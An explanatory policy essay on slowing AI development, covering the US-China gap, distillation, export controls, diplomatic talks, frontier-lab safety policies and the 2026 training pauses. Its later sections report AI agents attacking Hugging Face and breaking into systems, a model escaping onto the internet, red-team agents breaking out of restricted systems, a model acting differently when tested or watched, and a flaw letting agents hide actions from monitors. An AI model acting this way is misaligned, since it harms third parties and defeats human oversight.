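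Release dates probably make China look closer than it is. American companies often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would make it about nine months.

ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, to estimate how much of China's progress comes from the US. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP estimates that this advantage alone should put the US about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. It thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that, or 6.5 months, through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measured.

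The 13-month figure is close to what the growth rates in the earlier overhang example imply. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a sixteenfold advantage is worth 12.3 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts a tenfold advantage at one to two years, compared with about 11 months at IFP's rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calculates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a company with a sixteenth of the compute could match a frontier model in 8 to 12 months without adding chips, though some of that efficiency may come from copying the leaders.

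IFP's figure for distillation is less certain than its figure for compute because it rests on little evidence, such as experiments in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that following the US is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one way to do so. Chinese companies can also buy training data and practice environments a few months after American companies do, at a fraction of the price. They can read about methods that work, hire people who know them, or steal models. Laboratories also know that something is worth trying once a rival has shown it is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release.

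Without such help, ChinaTalk estimates, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven.

### What the US would lose by slowing down

On IFP's figures, a sixteenfold difference in compute, or four doublings, corresponds to 13 months, so each halving of American compute would shorten the US lead by just over three months. The remaining lead also depends on how well distillation works as the gap narrows. Distillation might always close half the gap, or it might close a fixed 6.5 months until Chinese companies catch up and have no better models to copy.

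| Share of its compute the US keeps | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if distillation is always worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |
| An eighth | 2-fold | 3.3 months | 1.6 months | None |

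Distillation probably gets less useful as the gap between the two models narrows, because a student model that is nearly as good as its teacher has less to learn from it. But nobody has measured this effect, and whether the US could give up three quarters of its compute and still be ahead depends on it.

The table assumes that American compute stays at a fixed fraction of what it would have been. A freeze would shrink the American lead further each year, because Chinese compute would keep growing. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, the worldwide rate that Epoch AI reports, China would match the frozen American total in just under three years.

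A complete halt to training would use up the lead faster. Without American models to copy, Chinese companies would be about 13 months behind, so they would need about that long to pass the most advanced American models on their own. Copying could bring them close much sooner but couldn't take them past those models. By these estimates, Anthropic's six-week delay would shorten the lead by at most six weeks, even if every American company adopted it. A six-month halt could let China almost catch up, and a halt much longer than a year would give it the lead unless China stopped too or lost access to American chips. China would need more time if it also depends on American research and training data.

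In one of the two kinds of slowdown ChinaTalk considers, the US restricts what companies put into AI development, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that the US would lose a good part of its lead but probably stay ahead. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute would set the US back less than one might expect. Another is that China is short of chips. In *America First*, mtslive argues similarly that companies that rely on copying frontier models for their progress wouldn't necessarily take the lead if those models improved more slowly.

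The estimate is much less certain for limits on automated research than for limits on compute. METR found that AI had nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. If American companies gave up that speedup while Chinese companies gained it, China would catch up by about a month every month, and a seven-month lead would be gone in about seven months. Chinese companies might gain much less, because they have fewer chips to run AI researchers on. But coding, which makes up most of AI research, is also where China seems to have copied most. In February, Anthropic reported 16 million suspicious exchanges with its models, of which about 13 million came from a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax that focused on coding agents.

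In ChinaTalk's other case, American companies keep developing at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. If they delayed releases by an extra six months, Chinese companies would also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries might hardly change.

The American lead could even grow if companies waited longer to release their models. Suppose they now wait two months, and China is seven months behind the released models and nine behind the unreleased ones. If the wait rose to eight months and China stayed seven months behind the released models, it would be 15 months behind the unreleased ones. China's own chips should keep it from falling more than about 13 months behind, which would put its best models about five months behind the released American ones. China would then seem to the public to be catching up, because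 the visible gap would have shrunk from seven months to five, although the actual gap would have grown from nine months to about 13.

This depends on American companies keeping their unreleased models secret, and on China not stealing them. The companies would also earn less from each model, and banks and hospitals would wait longer for tools to defend themselves against cyberattacks. ChinaTalk expects the companies to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals. More importantly, companies can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so delaying release allows more testing but gives researchers no extra time before the companies build more dangerous systems.

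ChinaTalk interprets its results as supporting American regulation even without an agreement with China. The arithmetic supports this for limits that would delay American AI development by a few months, but not for a ten-year halt.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

The Chinese government's published plans focus more on using AI than on building AGI first. In 2017, the State Council set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for attention to general AI in April 2023, but the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that talk of a race oversimplifies two different strategies. Private investment drives American AI, which leads in large models and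 software agents, while state planning plays a bigger part in China, which leads in robots and other physical uses.

Astral Codex Ten describes the Chinese strategy as "fast follow". China accepts that it will be behind in chips and models for perhaps ten years, works on making its own chips, and tries to win by putting slightly older AI into factories, drones and weapons more quickly. On this account, Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence or in AI that rapidly improves itself. If they did, a gap of one or two years would worry them much more.

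If that is right, the US has less reason to fear that China will reach superintelligence first, but also less reason to expect that developing models faster would decide a war. A country that puts the second-best AI in a hundred thousand drones might beat one that has the best AI in a data centre. Neither slowing nor speeding up frontier development would do much about that danger.

Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the government's plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company ultimately aimed for superintelligence. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best model in early 2027, Tang Jie of the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) answered that it "won't take that long", according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's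 AI industry hard*.

Chinese companies have much less money to spend on AI than American ones. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years. According to Astral Codex Ten, China has no equivalent of the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they give away most of their best models. Brookings notes in an article on the two countries' strategies that a shortage of chips and capital has pushed Chinese companies to get more out of each chip.

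Beijing may change course as its companies' models get more dangerous. In July 2026, the same month that the Beijing company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Xi Jinping gave what ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* calls his biggest speech on AI so far. Trivium China, a research firm, says the government is trying to balance competitive models, security and control. It also says the commerce ministry has reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could affect how they release their models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether China will license, lock down or let the developer release the first Chinese model that can hack as well as Claude Mythos. The White House responded to Mythos by introducing something close to compulsory approval for frontier models. If Beijing did the same for its own reasons, China would also slow down a little.

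Chinese commentators have mostly treated the American debate about a slowdown as a trick. The state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the newspaper that no company would really slow down, since "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies protecting their investments.

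A state newspaper chose to print these views, so they don't show what Chinese leaders think in private. But Amodei does call for controls on China along with a slowdown in his essay, and it's hard to see how a Chinese reader could take the two as a neutral safety measure.

### Who gains from talk of a race

American critics have made similar accusations against their own industry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's 2025 inauguration and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "must win the AI war". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. Companies that want contracts and fewer rules benefit when the government believes it is in a race.

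80,000 Hours points to a mismatch between what some supporters of racing say and what they want. Sacks said every month counted, but in the White House he pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad. The New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while shaping policy. Sacks says ethics officials approved his position. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" and that the US should respond by selling it more Nvidia chips, to keep its developers dependent on American technology. Huang's argument could be right, but American cloud companies are short of chips, so selling chips to China often leaves fewer for American companies.

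Anthropic also gains from the policies it recommends, since chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors. These motives don't mean the argument about China is false, but they are a good reason to rely on measurements of the gap and of each side's resources rather than on claims by people who sell AI or chips.

### Slowing only China

Export controls appeal to people who want more time for safety because they slow China and leave the US free to use the time. In early 2025, just after DeepSeek surprised investors with a cheap and capable model, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that its success made the controls even more important. Later that year, Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor within American control that could let China close the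 gap.

China can't yet replace the chips it loses. According to 80,000 Hours, the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China does. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. US rules also block sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's total AI computing capacity equals 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

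Chinese companies get around US limits on chip exports in several ways. This year they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the limits. Smugglers have relabelled banned chips with an invented brand. Most of all, companies rent chips abroad, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases, planning to train a model on rented servers and fly it home. According to IFP, rented computing makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth.

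A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for supplying large amounts of this computing power from overseas data centres to Chinese companies. Some operators that already supply it need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) IFP's figures imply that China would fall back by about 1.4 months if it lost all its rented computing, and by about 2.8 months if it also lost the smuggled chips.

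Distillation matters more. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged over 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block suspicious users. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but the company expects them to find ways around it. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Companies can also learn from the code a model writes and the tools it uses, which remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

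If the US ended distillation and cut off all rented and smuggled chips, it would gain about nine months. It could then reduce its compute to about a seventh and still be as far ahead as it is now, or to a little over a third if these measures worked half as well. This is the strongest numerical support for Amodei's claim that the US can slow down and stay ahead. But the gain would take time, because Chinese companies would keep the chips and models they already have.

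Early reports suggest the measures are having some effect. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. People familiar with the company partly blamed the new safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could delay the model into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. It denies that distillation explains the quality of Kimi K3 and credits changes in the model's design instead.

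The largest Chinese companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips and will suffer less than the start-ups, though Tencent's president has said its model training will slow. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of the leading Western developers. Memory is still a bottleneck. The Chinese maker CXMT has begun producing a type that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

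The main objection to export controls is that they sharpen the rivalry that makes a slowdown difficult. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the contest over chips has already delayed an international framework for safe AI. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from China's Fudan University, describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as theft and a national security threat. Controls also give China more reason to build its own chips, and once it can, the US will lose its best means of pressure. Beijing seems to want that independence anyway. When the US approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government told companies to hold off on buying it.

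Drawing on Roussel and colleagues' game between two states, The New Indian Express says that when a leader wants to pause and a laggard keeps sprinting, a greater fear of catastrophe would make the laggard stop, but a smaller supply of chips would not. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about AI accidents with Beijing. A chip shortage still limits how fast the laggard can sprint, so controls may be useful even if they don't persuade it to stop. But they can't produce an agreement unless the US is prepared to relax them in return.

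One speaker in a discussion of the competition from CFR, a foreign policy think tank, recommended the opposite. The speaker said the US probably can't stop distillation completely, so it should cut Chinese companies off from American computing power so that they can't finish training their models or serve them to customers.

### Talks between the two governments

On 25 September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, but the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"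 dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

In November, Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before leaving for China, he said the two sides would advance the talks at Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, but warned that they should have no illusions about their differences.

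Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the day the new American rule on overseas computing took effect. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent also said the US would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

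VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement on military decisions doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting. By early December, neither government seemed to have published an account of a formal session of the dialogue, so the Shenzhen meeting may have been the promised exchange. Nothing the two sides have announced limits how fast either develops AI. At a summit in Shenzhen the same week, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and in need of care, and he has said the US opposes any "globalist regulation" of it.

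A hotline could still help, because a quick warning might keep Beijing from treating an AI system's accidental attack on Chinese networks as an American attack. Methods for testing models could also become part of a later agreement, which would need a way to check that both sides complied. Checking would be hard because, from outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks much like one answering users' questions. The New Indian Express compares the problem to the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance.

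Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks China won't sign a deal that leaves it in second place forever. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he suggests that the US should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to encourage a deal in which both sides slow down. His view conflicts with the hope of using a negotiated slowdown to preserve the American lead. If he is right, the US can use its present lead to slow down for some months without an agreement, but it will have to offer China something closer to equality to get both countries to slow down for years.

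## Whether careful companies should stay at the frontier

Some AI companies justify their work by applying the argument for racing China to competition between companies. They say that if a cautious company stopped building frontier models, less careful companies would lead instead. A cautious company that keeps up can build the most powerful systems itself, set standards that others copy and have more influence over the law.

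A careful company lowers the overall risk by staying at the frontier only if its safer practices outweigh the danger that competition adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless company would create a 20 percent risk of catastrophe by building AGI, and a careful one only 12 percent. If the careful company quits, the risk is 20 percent. If it stays and has an even chance of getting there first, the average risk is 16 percent. But competition leaves both companies less time for safety work. If that adds more than four percentage points of risk, the careful company should have quit. If the careless company copies enough of its rival's safety practices to lower its own risk to 16 percent, the average falls to 14 percent, and staying is worthwhile as long as competition adds less than six points. The careful company must also be willing to hold back a system that it finds too dangerous,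 or it may be no safer than its rival.

### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

Google bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. (The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.) In December 2015, Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit. They wanted one of the leading laboratories to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

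OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified.

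Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) recounts that Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, before he left and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Amodei now describes the founding idea as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic would build AI carefully and publish its safety methods, and its example would push other companies to do the same. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But Anthropic does need to be a serious competitor, because a company with few customers and few good researchers would have little influence on the others.

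The same reasoning can justify a new company whenever somebody distrusts the existing ones. Altman and Musk distrusted Google and co-founded OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start their own company. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023 after saying he wanted to create a third option. Each founder may have been right about the others, but the number of companies trying to build AGI went up every time.

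### Comparing the companies

Nobody can yet measure which company is most likely to build a superintelligence safely. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ for its safety practices, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company it graded scored above D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI at or above human level. Those grades suggest that Anthropic was somewhat more careful than its rivals, but that a company could rank first without being very careful.

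Events in 2026 make the differences look smaller still. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, while Google disclosed its own only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. This is some evidence that Anthropic is more open, but it doesn't show that its models are safer.

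Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small by training models carefully, looking inside them and holding them back when something seems wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Careful work clearly prevents many failures in today's models. But if nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, even the most careful company may fail, and the real gap in risk could be much narrower than the 20 percent versus 12 percent in the example.

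### What rivals copy

Rivals copy some of Anthropic's practices. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Amodei says hiring helps good practices spread. When someone chooses Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. He is describing his own company's influence, so the claim deserves some caution, but it is plausible because AI companies compete so hard for researchers.

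However, a company may not need to be in the lead to have this influence. Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works from behind, only less powerfully. thezvi takes this as a reason for Anthropic to stop trying to lead. A company a few months behind the frontier could still hire good people and publish its safety methods, and it would put less pressure on others to hurry.

Companies at the frontier do push each other to go faster. After OpenAI, which Altman and Musk had started as a counterweight to Google, released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried out a chatbot of their own. Anthropic was more restrained. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and released it to the public only in March 2023, when other companies had models about as good.

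Anthropic now leads more often, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a wide plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic removed the details of what drives the speedup from METR's public report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said they were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Keeping methods secret slows imitation, but rivals can still see how good the released models are and feel pressure to match them.

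### Promises to stop

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required the company to pause training temporarily if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safety and security measures each one required.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead relies on a roadmap of safety goals and reports on model risks, with rules for outside review. The policy also separates what Anthropic recommends for the industry from what it will do itself, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One executive said it made no sense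 to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

This condition has some logic, since only a company with a lead can stop without falling behind. But Amodei himself says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have a lead large enough to require it to pause. The most dangerous moment could easily come when two companies are level.

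The change also damaged trust in companies' promises. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender of the new version admitted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was committing to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A reader replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers now think Anthropic broke its commitments and expect it to do little that would interfere with its business.

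OpenAI had given itself a similar option a year earlier. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, has allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) leaves out these conditions when it describes the rule as permission to cut corners because someone else has.

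OpenAI's exception makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If anyone can already use a rival's model to write a computer virus, OpenAI prevents little harm by stopping its own model from writing the same virus. But each model that might escape human control adds its own danger. If two companies each release a model with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 10 percent.

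Under even a strict rule, someone has to decide when a company has reached the limit. In November, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. McCandlish promised a separate analysis by Anthropic that would include where the company stood against the policy. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it believed it couldn't build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince it.

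### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Anthropic suspended some of its own tests and training that summer. Both companies slowed down again in the autumn.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
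| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No fixed length |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
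| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI paused frontier training in September after a research model escaped onto the internet through a configuration error. During the pause, the company set teams of agents to break out of its restricted systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, they found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Eleven days was long enough to make real improvements to security,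 but it is much too short for most alignment research.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests. But it released the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September even though, according to 80,000 Hours, outside testers had told the company that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. GPT-6 Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

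Anthropic's training delay didn't follow an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, after moving dozens earlier. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

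The companies' rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and Google announced the first Gemini 4 model the day before the pause ended. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, before it announced its own pause in releases. Anthropic's customers may not notice that pause until they would have expected the next model.

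Amodei calls Anthropic's delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure. As a rough example, suppose a company earns $60 billion a year and its next model would raise that by a fifth. The company keeps selling its old models while it waits, so a six-week delay loses only the increase, about $1.4 billion. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by selling shares. The loss would be larger if customers or researchers left for good.

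Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't panic, but a single day in a volatile market is weak evidence. The company's value had fallen from $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading, to around $1.3 trillion within two weeks.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks and survive. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested earlier in 2026 that no AI company could slow down alone, but Anthropic did so in November. It's much less clear that a company could survive stopping for a year. Six weeks is already a large part of a lead of a few months, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had plenty of money and popular products to sell in the meantime. A smaller company might not recover from a pause of the same length.

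### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei proposed a way for careful companies to slow down without falling behind. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from models that weak. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models act on their own, cheat and deceive well enough to be worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage.

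His first step is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks like this. Without such access, rivals would have to take each other's word that they had slowed down.

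The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. This would need government support, because competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China's. The first step was the only one Anthropic could take alone, and the company committed to it immediately.

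Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Musk posted that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the proposal too, according to Alberto. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. He implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. Expressing support also required little of companies that made no promises of their own.

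By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies including Google, Meta and xAI signed in September, encourages similar measures. thezvi says the companies have not given evaluators full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. Outside reviewers can still find problems that a company has missed. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

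The second step has produced no binding limits, so in November Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Companies would also have to accept independent testing and embedded evaluators, and the government could block training as well as release. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei had by then concluded that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves without further checks.

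His limit on self-improvement is the most concrete of these ideas. He wants the law to make companies wait at least 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research on its successors, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. This would replace Anthropic's own 14-day wait, which exempts safety work. If a company produced a new frontier model every four months, a 90-day wait would leave it only about one month to use each model for this research before the next one arrived. During the wait, it could still use the older model.

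A general limit on the pace of development would be harder to write. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Companies could disagree about whether a model with better coding but worse reasoning had advanced it, and the strongest models are often unreleased. Lambert still prefers pacing to a pause.

The third step has so far led to talks and a hotline between the United States and China, but no limits on either country.

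### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Critics suspect that Amodei wants rules that would keep Anthropic ahead. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative American site, argues that his proposed evaluators would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to the company. Freedom Bunker reports a similar argument from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil. He said that regulation designed for companies with many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and keep start-ups out. He also complained that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down.

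Amodei's proposals partly protect start-ups. The framework Anthropic published in June applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most start-ups are far below those limits. In November, Amodei also opposed preventing states from passing stricter laws, and said that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would probably ask for the reverse on both points.

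The rules could still favour the largest companies over those just behind them. If testing and audits cost $100 million a year, that would be 10 percent of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.5 percent of a $20 billion one. Anthropic also wants to move eventually from limits based on computing power to ones based on capability, which could bring smaller companies under the rules as powerful models become cheaper to train. But a waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, would mostly slow the leaders and help others catch up.

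Hot Air's concern about the evaluators is reasonable too, since a company could pressure people who depend on it for access or money. But METR, the group Amodei named as an example, published a report showing that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. This embarrassing finding came out two weeks before Anthropic sold its shares. A government agency that chose and paid the evaluators would remove much of the conflict of interest.

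Amodei's motives are hard to judge from the proposal. A company that sincerely feared a race would want rules that bind its rivals, because it would lose customers by slowing down alone. But a company that wanted to weaken its rivals would ask for much the same thing. Anthropic's willingness to delay its own training before any law required it is better evidence of sincerity, though a six-week delay is a small sacrifice compared with what it would lose if regulators could stop its training for a year.

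## Whether accidents would build the will to slow down later

No American regulator can yet order a company to pause AI training for a year, because Congress hasn't given one that power. Some people who fear AI expect Congress to act only after an accident frightens it, and they think pushing for a slowdown before then is wasted effort or does harm. They call such an accident a warning shot, meaning one serious enough to show the danger but small enough to recover from.

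### Three arguments for waiting

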